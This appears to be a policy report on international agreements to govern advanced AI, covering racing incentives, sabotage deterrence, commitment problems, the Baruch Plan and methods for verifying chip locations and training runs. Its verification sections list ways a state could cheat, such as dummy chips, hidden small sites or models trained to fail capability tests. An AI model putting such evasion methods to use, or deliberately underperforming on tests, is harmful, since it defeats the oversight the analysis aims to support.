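The most important clause would specify what happens if the later talks fail. If the temporary rules lapse, a state that expects to win a race can start one by refusing every proposal. If the rules continue, any party that likes them can block a replacement, and they may become permanent. The date of the talks also matters, because parties that meet too early will have learned nothing and can simply extend the rules, while if they meet after one side has pulled far ahead, that side will in effect write the replacement.

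Staged renegotiation divides the bargain into periods. Forethought suggests that a first deal between great powers could cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest nearer the end of that period. A bad decision would then affect only one stage rather than a country's whole future. This also helps governments that cannot predict what they will come to value. The Antarctic Treaty's provision for a review after 30 years may likewise have made it easier to sign.

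Forethought points out, however, that the party with more power at each renewal will get better terms, which destroys much of the insurance that made the early deal attractive. Because both sides can foresee this, the agreement might break down years before it expires. Suppose they have agreed to equal shares until 2046. In 2045 each would gain by secretly building up its AI for the talks, so each would want to start in 2044 to get ahead of the other.

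Twenty years is also a very long time in AI development. If AI beats top experts within a year or two, as some forecasters expect, the first renewal would come long after the race was over. Shorter stages would leave less time for the balance of power to shift between renewals, but would give the parties more occasions to race. To keep the insurance, the first treaty would have to guarantee each side a minimum share in every later stage, whatever the balance of power. That guarantee would still be a permanent promise, though a smaller one.

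### Conditions for lifting a limit

An agreement that restricts AI development could instead last until the danger has fallen. Finke examines how states might define that point, assuming that China and the NATO countries have capped the computing power used to train any one model. The cap would rise in steps as conditions were met. It would slow progress but not stop it, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models.

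Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. Their exit terms deal mainly with states that want to leave early.

Finke uses personal judgement to rate each possible condition on four criteria, listed here in order of importance. A condition should be accurate, tracking the real risk even when companies try to game it. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving a state some way out if its views change. Everyone should be able to verify that it has been met, and it should have worked in earlier treaties.

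| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit stays unless all agree | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A state withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
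| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body writes the condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Only progress on preparedness scores high on accuracy, and it is hard to define precisely. A treaty might, for instance, require a capable model that resists every attempt to make it produce dangerous material before the treaty's limit is relaxed. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too early.

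The rating for incidents seems too favorable. Finke concedes that a quiet period under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and that anyone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. A condition that is too strict would also do harm. People would go without the medicines and wealth that safe AI could bring, and governments that thought the danger had passed would look for a way out of the limits.

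Finke recommends combining several of these conditions. The limits would apply from the start, and a new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions for relaxing them. The parties would have to approve its proposals. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The plan follows the two-step approach of the ozone regime, but adds binding limits at the outset because AI moves much faster.

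The plan gives experts time to learn, but the fixed date brings back racing. Companies that expected the treaty to end would stockpile chips and prepare their largest training runs in the final year. Finke notes that the limits might therefore have to cover those preparations too. Requiring the parties' approval for an extension also gives power to whichever party is most willing to let the treaty expire. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to shortly before the deadline. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired with no limits to replace it.

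A state could also withdraw from Finke's agreement after extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. That period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead if a country outside the treaty began building one. But the clause would also let the leading member leave in order to race, and its rivals would have only four months to respond. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

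## Why a leading state might sign, and whether it would keep its word

A treaty that the leading state can leave on four months' notice protects the others only while that state has reasons to stay. The United States also needs reasons to sign, since it would have to give up some of its lead.

### The case for pressing ahead

Americans who want to race argue that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and that the world would be safer if a democracy built it first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A large lead might also make development safer, because a country far ahead can slow down at a dangerous moment and still stay ahead. *Against racing to AGI* sets out this view before criticising it, and includes the argument that safety researchers learn more from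 powerful models than from weak ones, so slower development might also slow their work.

Racers also say that agreements constrain only the states that honour them. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. The United States had already given up its offensive programme and did not learn the scale of the Soviet one for almost twenty years. If China cheated on an AI treaty with similar success, the result could be much worse.

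A government might decide to race even if it took the dangers seriously. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of an American superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, it should go ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this example to show how a state concerned with its own survival might gamble with everyone's. But an agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5% would make holding back the safer choice.

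### Why racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

If China believed that an American superintelligence would cancel its nuclear deterrent, it would have good reason to attack before the Americans finished building it. China might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could try to hide the project, but its size would make that very hard. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but in such a close race neither side would have time to spare for safety. Better security would not solve the problem, because a rival that could no longer keep up by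 stealing the technology would have more reason to attack.

Winning the race would also be dangerous for the United States. A system that could defeat any army could defeat the American one. A decisive advantage would probably come from very rapid progress, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the system were controlled, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as America had over other countries, so winning might end American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

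That last point is a strong reply to the claim that a democratic lead is safer, but a Chinese victory could still be worse. A country with courts, elections and a free press has at least some chance of keeping such a project under control.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, while racers usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one state, using Katzke and Futerman's numbers for the trust dilemma and those in *Against racing to AGI* for the prisoner's dilemma.

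| Outcome for one state | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. In the trust dilemma, each state does best by doing what its rival does. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is a race that starts because each state expects the other to race.

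The payoffs also determine how much trust is necessary. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better as long as *q* is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspection could be far from perfect and still work.

But the result depends on how much a government values winning alone. If it valued winning alone at 9 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 50% sure its rival would cooperate. If it valued it above 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for a low number, but a president who thinks that American engineers can control superintelligence, and that American institutions can control the engineers, will choose a higher one.

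*Against racing to AGI* revises the prisoner's dilemma more cautiously. It lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the lead may not prove decisive. Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint, but a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still do better to race. The paper therefore looks for ways to influence the rival's choice, and warns that a country that starts racing may convince its rival to do the same.

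### When the leader holds back and the laggard does not

In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the payoffs vary with how large the leader's advantage is, how much the winner gains and how bad the two states think it would be to lose control. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In their model, each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. Four situations can result:

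- **Harmony:** both states fear losing control so much that they pause without needing reassurance.
- **Trust:** each will pause if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe.

Preemption is most likely when the United States and China are almost level, and a lead of a few months may be small enough to count. Subversion is a problem for the hope that the United States could simply set an example, because the leader's caution gives the laggard its chance. An agreement would have to change China's incentives as well as America's.

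Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for a moratorium currently look narrow, but they expect those conditions to widen as more people come to fear losing control. They also find that pausing is more attractive when states are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. Breakthroughs could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, unless they also made leaders more afraid.

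### War and sabotage

Rivals can also push the leading state to sign by threatening to harm it if it refuses. The most extreme threat is preventive war, in which rivals attack now because they expect the leading state to be too strong later. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, countries that were behind in the AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Real attackers might begin by using cyberweapons or conventional missiles against data centres, hoping to keep the war limited.

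Past cases give some reason to doubt this threat. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons. When the United States had a nuclear monopoly, it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. Patell and Guest cite researchers who rate preventive war over AI anywhere from quite likely to very unlikely. The threat lasts only until the leader gains a decisive advantage, so a rival that takes the danger seriously is under pressure to act early.

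Rivals could threaten to sabotage a leading state's AI project. Under the mutual assured AI malfunction that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy*, no state would try to dominate the others through AI, because it would expect them to disable its project. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), rivals could start with cyberattacks or by corrupting a model, and go as far as destroying data centres or the chip supply chain. Precedents include the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, which delayed Iran's programme but did not end it.

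Such a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, objects that nobody has defined which AI developments would justify an attack, and that rivals could not monitor them anyway. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at the RAND think tank, argues that the basic threat is not credible because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons.

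In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that governments will threaten sabotage whatever scholars think of it, so it is better to agree on rules that make the threats less dangerous. This is a reasonable defence of planning for sabotage, but it does not show that sabotage would work.

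Even if the threat of sabotage works now, it probably won't work indefinitely. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make the same progress without enormous data centres, and that training may spread across many sites. The leader could also use its AI to find and repair flaws in its software. Its rivals might then be able to threaten only missile strikes, a threat that would be less believable and more dangerous. The threat of sabotage is most useful to a state that is behind for starting negotiations while the leader is still vulnerable.

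### What middle powers could do together

Countries without a frontier developer or a large nuclear arsenal can pressure the United States in other ways. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists the threats in the first column of this table.

| Threat | Why Washington might doubt it | When it would expire |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips or the machines that make them | The countries that supply them rely on American customers and often on American protection | When the leader has enough chips for the critical months |
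| Close their markets to American AI | Their own companies would lose the best tools | When the leader's economy no longer needs foreign customers |
| Forbid their citizens to work on American projects | Researchers could ignore the ban or change nationality | When AI does most of the research |
| Build a rival AI programme, or supply China | It would take years and huge sums, or provoke American retaliation | When the leader is too far ahead to catch |

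The chip threat is the strongest of these. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American parts, so Washington can make a threat of its own.

A coalition would be harder to ignore than any one of its members. Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies agree on terms among themselves before approaching the United States. Its candidates are America's seven partners in the coalition of democracies described earlier, plus New Zealand. The plan's weakness is that Washington could offer one of them a better deal to leave. Japan and South Korea would find such an offer especially hard to refuse because they depend on American troops for their defence.

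Forethought replies that the threats need not be very believable if the coalition asks for little. Under its plan, the United States would keep a majority of votes in a joint AGI project, share the cost with its partners, and get priority access to their chips. These benefits might persuade an American president who thinks AI will be about as important as electricity. A president who expects an intelligence explosion would see more at stake, and would have to take the threats more seriously because frightened countries might carry them out.

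The partners would also want leverage that lasted after they signed. Forethought proposes that each founding member should be able to shut down the project's data centres and should hold part of the encrypted models. This would make it harder for the United States to take over. But half the data centres would be on American soil, and an American government that planned to break the agreement could build others elsewhere.

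### Sharing technology instead of paying

The leader could also reward a laggard for staying out of the race, most obviously with money. But the laggard has reason to refuse payments spread over time, because the leader can stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and go on racing.

The pact in *The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, avoids both problems because the leader compensates the laggard by sharing discoveries. These discoveries keep the laggard advanced enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get help with civilian nuclear power in return.

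When being first is very valuable, an agreement to share works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and one far behind cannot make the leader share anything. A lead of a few months may be too small, and an intelligence explosion could make it too large before the two governments had finished negotiating. General-purpose AI also makes it hard to decide what to share, since a better method for designing medicines may also help someone design weapons.

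### The commitment problem

The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that two states can go to war even if both know everything about each other and both would prefer a peaceful deal. This happens when power is about to shift and the rising state cannot promise not to use its future strength. Scholars call this a commitment problem.

Suppose the United States and China are dividing benefits worth 100 units now and 1,000 units later. If China fights now, it has a 50% chance of winning everything, and the war destroys 20% of the total. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 1,100 × 0.8 = 440 units to China. If China waits, American AI will reduce China's chance of winning a later war to 5%, so fighting then would be worth only 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 40 units.

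Both countries would gain if the United States promised China 450 units later and honored the promise. The United States would keep 650 units, whereas fighting would be worth only 440 to it. But once it was strong, it would have no reason to hand over more than 40. Even if it gave China all 100 of today's units, China could count on only 140 in total, so China fights even though both countries know the deal would be better for them.

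In this example, however, if war would destroy more than 80% of the total, the United States could keep the peace by giving China what is available today. Nuclear weapons are therefore a reason to doubt that a shift in power would lead to all-out war, but less of a reason to doubt that it would lead to sabotage, which might harm the attacker far less.

Patell and Guest describe two problems that AI would make worse. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty that would matter to the United States today might mean nothing to it once it dominated the world and AI had made it vastly richer. The second, the type-shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change. The United States negotiated a nuclear deal with Iran under one president in 2015 and left it under the next in 2018, although its power had not changed dramatically. A Chinese leader might believe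 an American president completely and still worry about that president's successor.

### Ways to make restraint believable

Patell and Guest argue that the United States would itself benefit from restraint towards its rivals, because restraint would make a preventive war less likely. The table lists the main ways to make such restraint believable.

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
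| Tie its hands by making it costly to break a promise | A public pledge, backed by a law that Congress must approve a first strike | A state that dominates everyone has little need of a good reputation |
| Accept costs now to show good intentions | Spend heavily on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | An aggressive government would pay too, then break its promise later |
| Put valuable assets in others' hands | Keep AI chips abroad and use them remotely | The assets may be worth little beside the prize, or the owner may seize them back |
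| Foreclose the option of attacking | Build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | Rivals cannot be sure that no other weapons exist |
| Trigger automatic punishment | Cut power to military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike | Sensors can be wrong, and new data centres might lack the switch |

A promise backed by a penalty works only if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by breaking the promise. If that government expected to gain $50 trillion from dominating the world, a $1 trillion penalty would not deter it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited.

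Sunk costs, which a state bears whatever it does later, work even less well. They can reveal good intentions only if a peaceful government is more willing to bear them than an aggressive one. Here the aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding an early war, because it wants time to build the AI that will let it dominate, so it would willingly bear the same costs.

Foreclosure guarantees would solve the problem completely if they worked, because the United States would lose the ability to attack. Developers might, for example, train AI systems to refuse any request to help conquer another country. But users can get today's models to do things their developers tried to prevent. The restriction would also have to survive in every later model these systems helped build. And an AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that somebody else could turn into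 weapons.

Keeping chips abroad looks more practical. The United States could keep using them for ordinary work, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. A large enough stock might deter an attack for a while. Patell and Guest acknowledge that Washington would be very unlikely to accept this arrangement today.

They conclude that the United States would find it very hard to make its restraint credible if rivals were certain that it would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. It would be much easier if rivals were unsure. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The combined risk is 15%. If war would be a tenth as bad for China as losing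 its independence, China would accept a risk of up to 10%, so it would attack. Measures that cut the chance of the United States using its advantage this way from 50% to 30% would reduce the combined risk to 9%, and China would wait.

If China were certain about the first two, the United States would have to reduce the last chance below 10%. Modest measures such as laws and regular diplomacy may therefore be worth much more now than when a decisive advantage is obviously close. They might also only need to last until China caught up.

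### Growing in step and letting AI enforce the deal

An agreement to share power could avoid relying on restraint if neither side ever became strong enough to break it safely. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could agree to grow at rates that preserve their initial balance of power. If one grew too fast, the other would retaliate. This can work if each can see what the other has and cares enough about future cooperation. It also requires that no single breach can be decisive, because the other side could not punish a decisive breach afterward.

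Such a balance may require both sides to stay vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so that each could still retaliate against the other. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew to build defences. An AI breakthrough might be easier to develop in secret than a missile shield, and the other side would have less time to respond.

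AI might provide stronger guarantees. Each state could hand part of its decision-making to an AI system that would retaliate against a breach even if its human leaders would prefer to give in. It could also install a system that would damage the state's own assets if the state cheated. The Soviet Union built a crude version of the first idea, known as Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Forethought thinks AI could make the response proportionate to the offence. But each side would have to verify what the other's system would do, and a mistake could start the conflict the system was meant to prevent.

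Forethought imagines that the two powers could instead build an impartial military force, run by AI systems they had jointly designed to uphold the treaty. In the past, anyone who seized such a force would have controlled the world. Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI could be tamper-proof and easy for both sides to check. But if the designers made a mistake, they would have created an army that neither country could overrule.

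A slower alternative is for the two countries to merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. That made war between them harder to imagine, but it took decades and began among countries that had become allies.

Forethought is unsure whether any of these methods would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because states could combine several. Timing is a serious difficulty because an AI enforcer has to be extremely reliable and probably very capable, so it may become available only after the shift in power has begun. An early agreement would need a simpler means of enforcement to last until then.

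### The Baruch Plan

The closest historical test came in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and offered to give them up. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines, and inspect the other stages. The permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto punishments for violations. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

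Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first agree to ban atomic weapons and would destroy all existing bombs within three months. Controls would come afterwards, and the veto would remain.

Under either order, one side would have had to act first and trust the other to keep its word. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If Washington then found a reason to keep them, Moscow would have lost its best means of responding. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Both sides had reason to be suspicious. The Soviet Union already had a crash programme, helped by spies in the Manhattan Project, and the United States tested two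 more bombs in the Pacific that July.

On 30 December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which reviews the years from 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But nine of the ten countries that voted in favour had no bombs to give up, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

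Historians disagree about why the plan failed. David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet bomb, thinks Stalin would have wanted one whatever the Americans did. Barton Bernstein blamed both governments, since neither would take the risks the other required. Some critics blame Baruch for insisting on punishments that no country could veto. Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, opposed this demand. If Holloway is right, better terms would have made little difference, and a determined state that is behind today might also refuse any deal that kept it there.

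The plan does show that a leading state may offer to give up a monopoly it expects to lose. American officials disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would need a few years or twenty to build a bomb, but few thought it would never build one. A United States that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have less reason to make such an offer.

Negotiators on AI could try to avoid the dispute over sequence by moving in small steps. Each country might shut down a twentieth of its largest data centres and let the other check before shutting down another twentieth. If one side cheated, the other could switch its machines back on. The United States and the Soviet Union had no way to trade uranium mines and atomic secrets a little at a time. But moving in small steps would work only for computing power, because a country that had revealed how to train a more capable model could not take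 that knowledge back.

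## What would have to be verifiable first

To verify that others are keeping a treaty on transformative AI, the parties would have to check where the advanced chips are, what large data centres are doing, how capable new models are, and whether anyone is running a secret project. For example, if two countries shut down their data centres a twentieth at a time, each would need to know that the other's machines are really off and that it has no others.

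Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey ways to verify such agreements. Both worked at MIRI, and Scher later helped draft the proposed agreement to postpone superintelligence. They assume the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars, and they want verification to make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. They think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they had to start very soon. But most of the methods need years of research, and until they are ready, inspectors would have to see much more than they would afterwards.

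### Where the chips are

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. A model is a file that anyone can copy, whereas an advanced chip has a serial number and costs around $30,000.

The simplest scheme needs no new technology. Each country declares the data centres that hold AI chips, a registry lists every chip with its owner and location, and inspectors check a random sample. The sample can be small. If the owner of 100,000 chips has secretly moved 1% of them, an inspector who checks 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing.

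A cheat would therefore have to replace the missing chips with something. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro did this after smuggling servers to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme used non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors would need to switch machines on as well as read the labels.

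Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that a regulator could pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to a nearby embassy. That would leave little time to fetch a chip from another country. The burden would be light, because data centres already swap out faulty chips.

Chips can also help prove their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 200 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which stops another computer from answering for it. A state that extracted the key could make a chip appear to be almost anywhere. The method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, since a chip has to be switched on and connected to reply.

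Some kinds of location checks are moving into commercial use. On 30 November 2026, the chip designer Nvidia said that foreign companies that rent out its chips will have to use its location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the tool covers about one in 200.

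Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and cites an estimate that timed replies can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres or show who is using the chip.

Nvidia's trade association has publicly called compulsory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster says that Nvidia's own representatives told him privately that they could do it.

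All this serves American export controls, so an American company and an American regulator would see the results. China would also want to know where American chips are, and would not trust Nvidia to tell it. A treaty could reuse the technique, but an organization that both governments trusted would have to run the servers.

### What the data centres are doing

A treaty would probably restrict the training of new models while letting people keep using existing ones. Both consist of the same basic arithmetic, so a party trying to cheat would try to disguise training as ordinary use.

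Inspectors could rule out training by checking that the power is off, but this would also stop everything useful. A less drastic method is to limit communication between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a few dozen to a few hundred chips are enough to answer users' questions. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Text could still get out, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this is one of the best options if governments need something soon, because it uses existing equipment and nobody has to read any code. It would hamper services that produce images or video, and would fail if developers learned to train models with much less communication.

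Power use is another clue, though a weak one on its own, since a state could make training look like ordinary use by running it perhaps 20% slower. But inspectors could read the code once, record the power pattern while an approved task ran, and later check only that the pattern had not changed.

The operator could keep a full record of a training run, including the data, the settings and versions of the model saved during training. To confirm that the record is accurate, inspectors would repeat a few short segments of the run on other computers and check whether the results matched. This takes far less computing than the original run, but it needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak.

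The operator then has to show that there was not enough time left for anything forbidden. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If a forbidden run needs all the chips for three months, the operator must account for more than three-quarters of those hours. Even 90% may not be enough if developers can spread training over several sites. Ten such data centres, each with 10% of its hours unexplained, would together have enough spare hours for four forbidden runs.

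Honest records can leave gaps too. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations may actually use 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheat could declare the larger figure and use the difference for something else.

Special hardware might eventually handle most of this verification. One design places a small secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could record what the chip does, control which other chips it can exchange data with, or stop it when a licence runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which ranks 20 such mechanisms by feasibility, finds that the ones treaties most need are still at the research stage. They include meters on the chips, proof of what a training run did, and off-switches in the hardware.

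### How capable the new models are

The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is, so governments may want to test each other's models directly. But a government could cheat by giving the testers a weaker version of its model, or by training the model to fail on certain questions.

Some chips already contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that could run only code both sides had approved and keep each side's data from the other. If the model ran in such an area during both testing and daily use, testers could confirm that the model in use was the one they had tested. Scher and Thiergart consider this nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but doubt that present chips could withstand attack by a determined state.

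Knowing what to test is harder, because researchers still struggle to design good tests and to bring out everything a model can do. If a country's model does something forbidden during a test, the country has broken the agreement, but passing the test doesn't prove that the country has complied.

### Whether there are secret projects

Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss prohibited work elsewhere. In the late 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared facilities in Iraq and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. It now uses a much wider range of information about each country.

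Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they need so much cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten measure data centre size in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. One computer program that searches satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has the kind of cooling units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

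These figures are for sites that nobody has tried to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger figure would be difficult. The evidence is thin, since the 10-megawatt boundary comes from a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they would have to search often, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre that Finke cites took about four months.

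People may reveal a secret project that satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of experts know enough to contribute to frontier AI or to the design and manufacture of its chips. Governments could track where these experts work, interview them, and protect those who report violations. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to work well because both have succeeded in other fields and can reveal almost any kind of cheating, including research that uses few chips.

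That may be too optimistic about authoritarian countries, where an engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors would take a much greater risk. It will also become less true everywhere as AI takes over AI research, because fewer people will need to know about a project.

### What is ready now

The times in this table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024, except in the last row, which they did not rate in the same way in their main discussion.

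| Method | Time needed | How a cheat might beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Under a year | Leave chips out of the first declaration |
| Inspections and chip counts | Under a year | Replace missing chips with dummies |
| Satellite images | Under a year | Use many small sites |
| Limits on connections between chips | Under a year | Train with less communication |
| Recorded power patterns | Under two years | Show inspectors the wrong code |
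| Timed replies from chips | Two to four years | Extract a chip's secret key |
| Repeating parts of a training run | One to five years | Hide extra work among repeated calculations |
| Secure processors that monitor chips | Two to five years | Plant a flaw during manufacture |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible now, with legal protection | Intimidate staff or involve very few people |

Two years later, the estimate for timed replies looks about right, although nobody has shown that Nvidia's tool could resist a hostile state. The secure processors are not ready. Scher and Thiergart think that once a design is finished, producing enough of them and fitting them to existing chips would take about another year. If the protection had to be part of the AI chip itself, the new chips would take over a year of normal production to make up most of the world's computing power.

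An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely on inspectors, cameras and cable checks, while one signed in 2031 might use hardware that reveals much less. Taken alone, this is a reason to wait and supports Winter and Bullock's case for building capacity first, but some of the difficulties grow with time.

### Why verification gets harder

Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers, who may sell to distributors, who sell to a scattered network of small resellers. American export records show how many chips went to each buyer in total, but not what is in a given building today. Of the 20.2 million chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are in Chinese hands. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and between hundreds of thousands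 and millions have no known owner.

If a registry recorded every new chip from the day it started, inspectors would only have to search for chips made before then. Each year of delay adds to the number they would have to find. A secret hoard would also shrink slowly. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year, and at that rate a hoard of 100,000 would lose about 450 a year.

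Meanwhile, a hoard of the same size becomes more useful as algorithms improve. Suppose experts believe that training a dangerous model would take 400 units of computing, and governments cautiously set the legal limit at 100. In the table, the amount needed halves every year. The right-hand columns show what a secret project would need to train the model in three months.

| Years after signing | Computing needed (limit: 100) | H100s needed | Power needed |
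|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 40,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 1 | 200 | 20,000 | 20 megawatts |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 3 | 50 | 5,000 | 5 megawatts |

After two years, the safety margin is gone. After three, a developer could openly build the dangerous model with half the legal limit. If the treaty also banned the model itself, a secret project could still train it at a site too small for satellites to find reliably, and could do so with 2,500 H100s if it took six months.

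The result depends heavily on the rate, which is only an assumption. If the requirement halved every two years, the model would still need 141 units after three years and remain above the limit. If it halved every six months, 6 units would be enough, and 625 H100s could run the model. Faster AI research makes the second case more likely.

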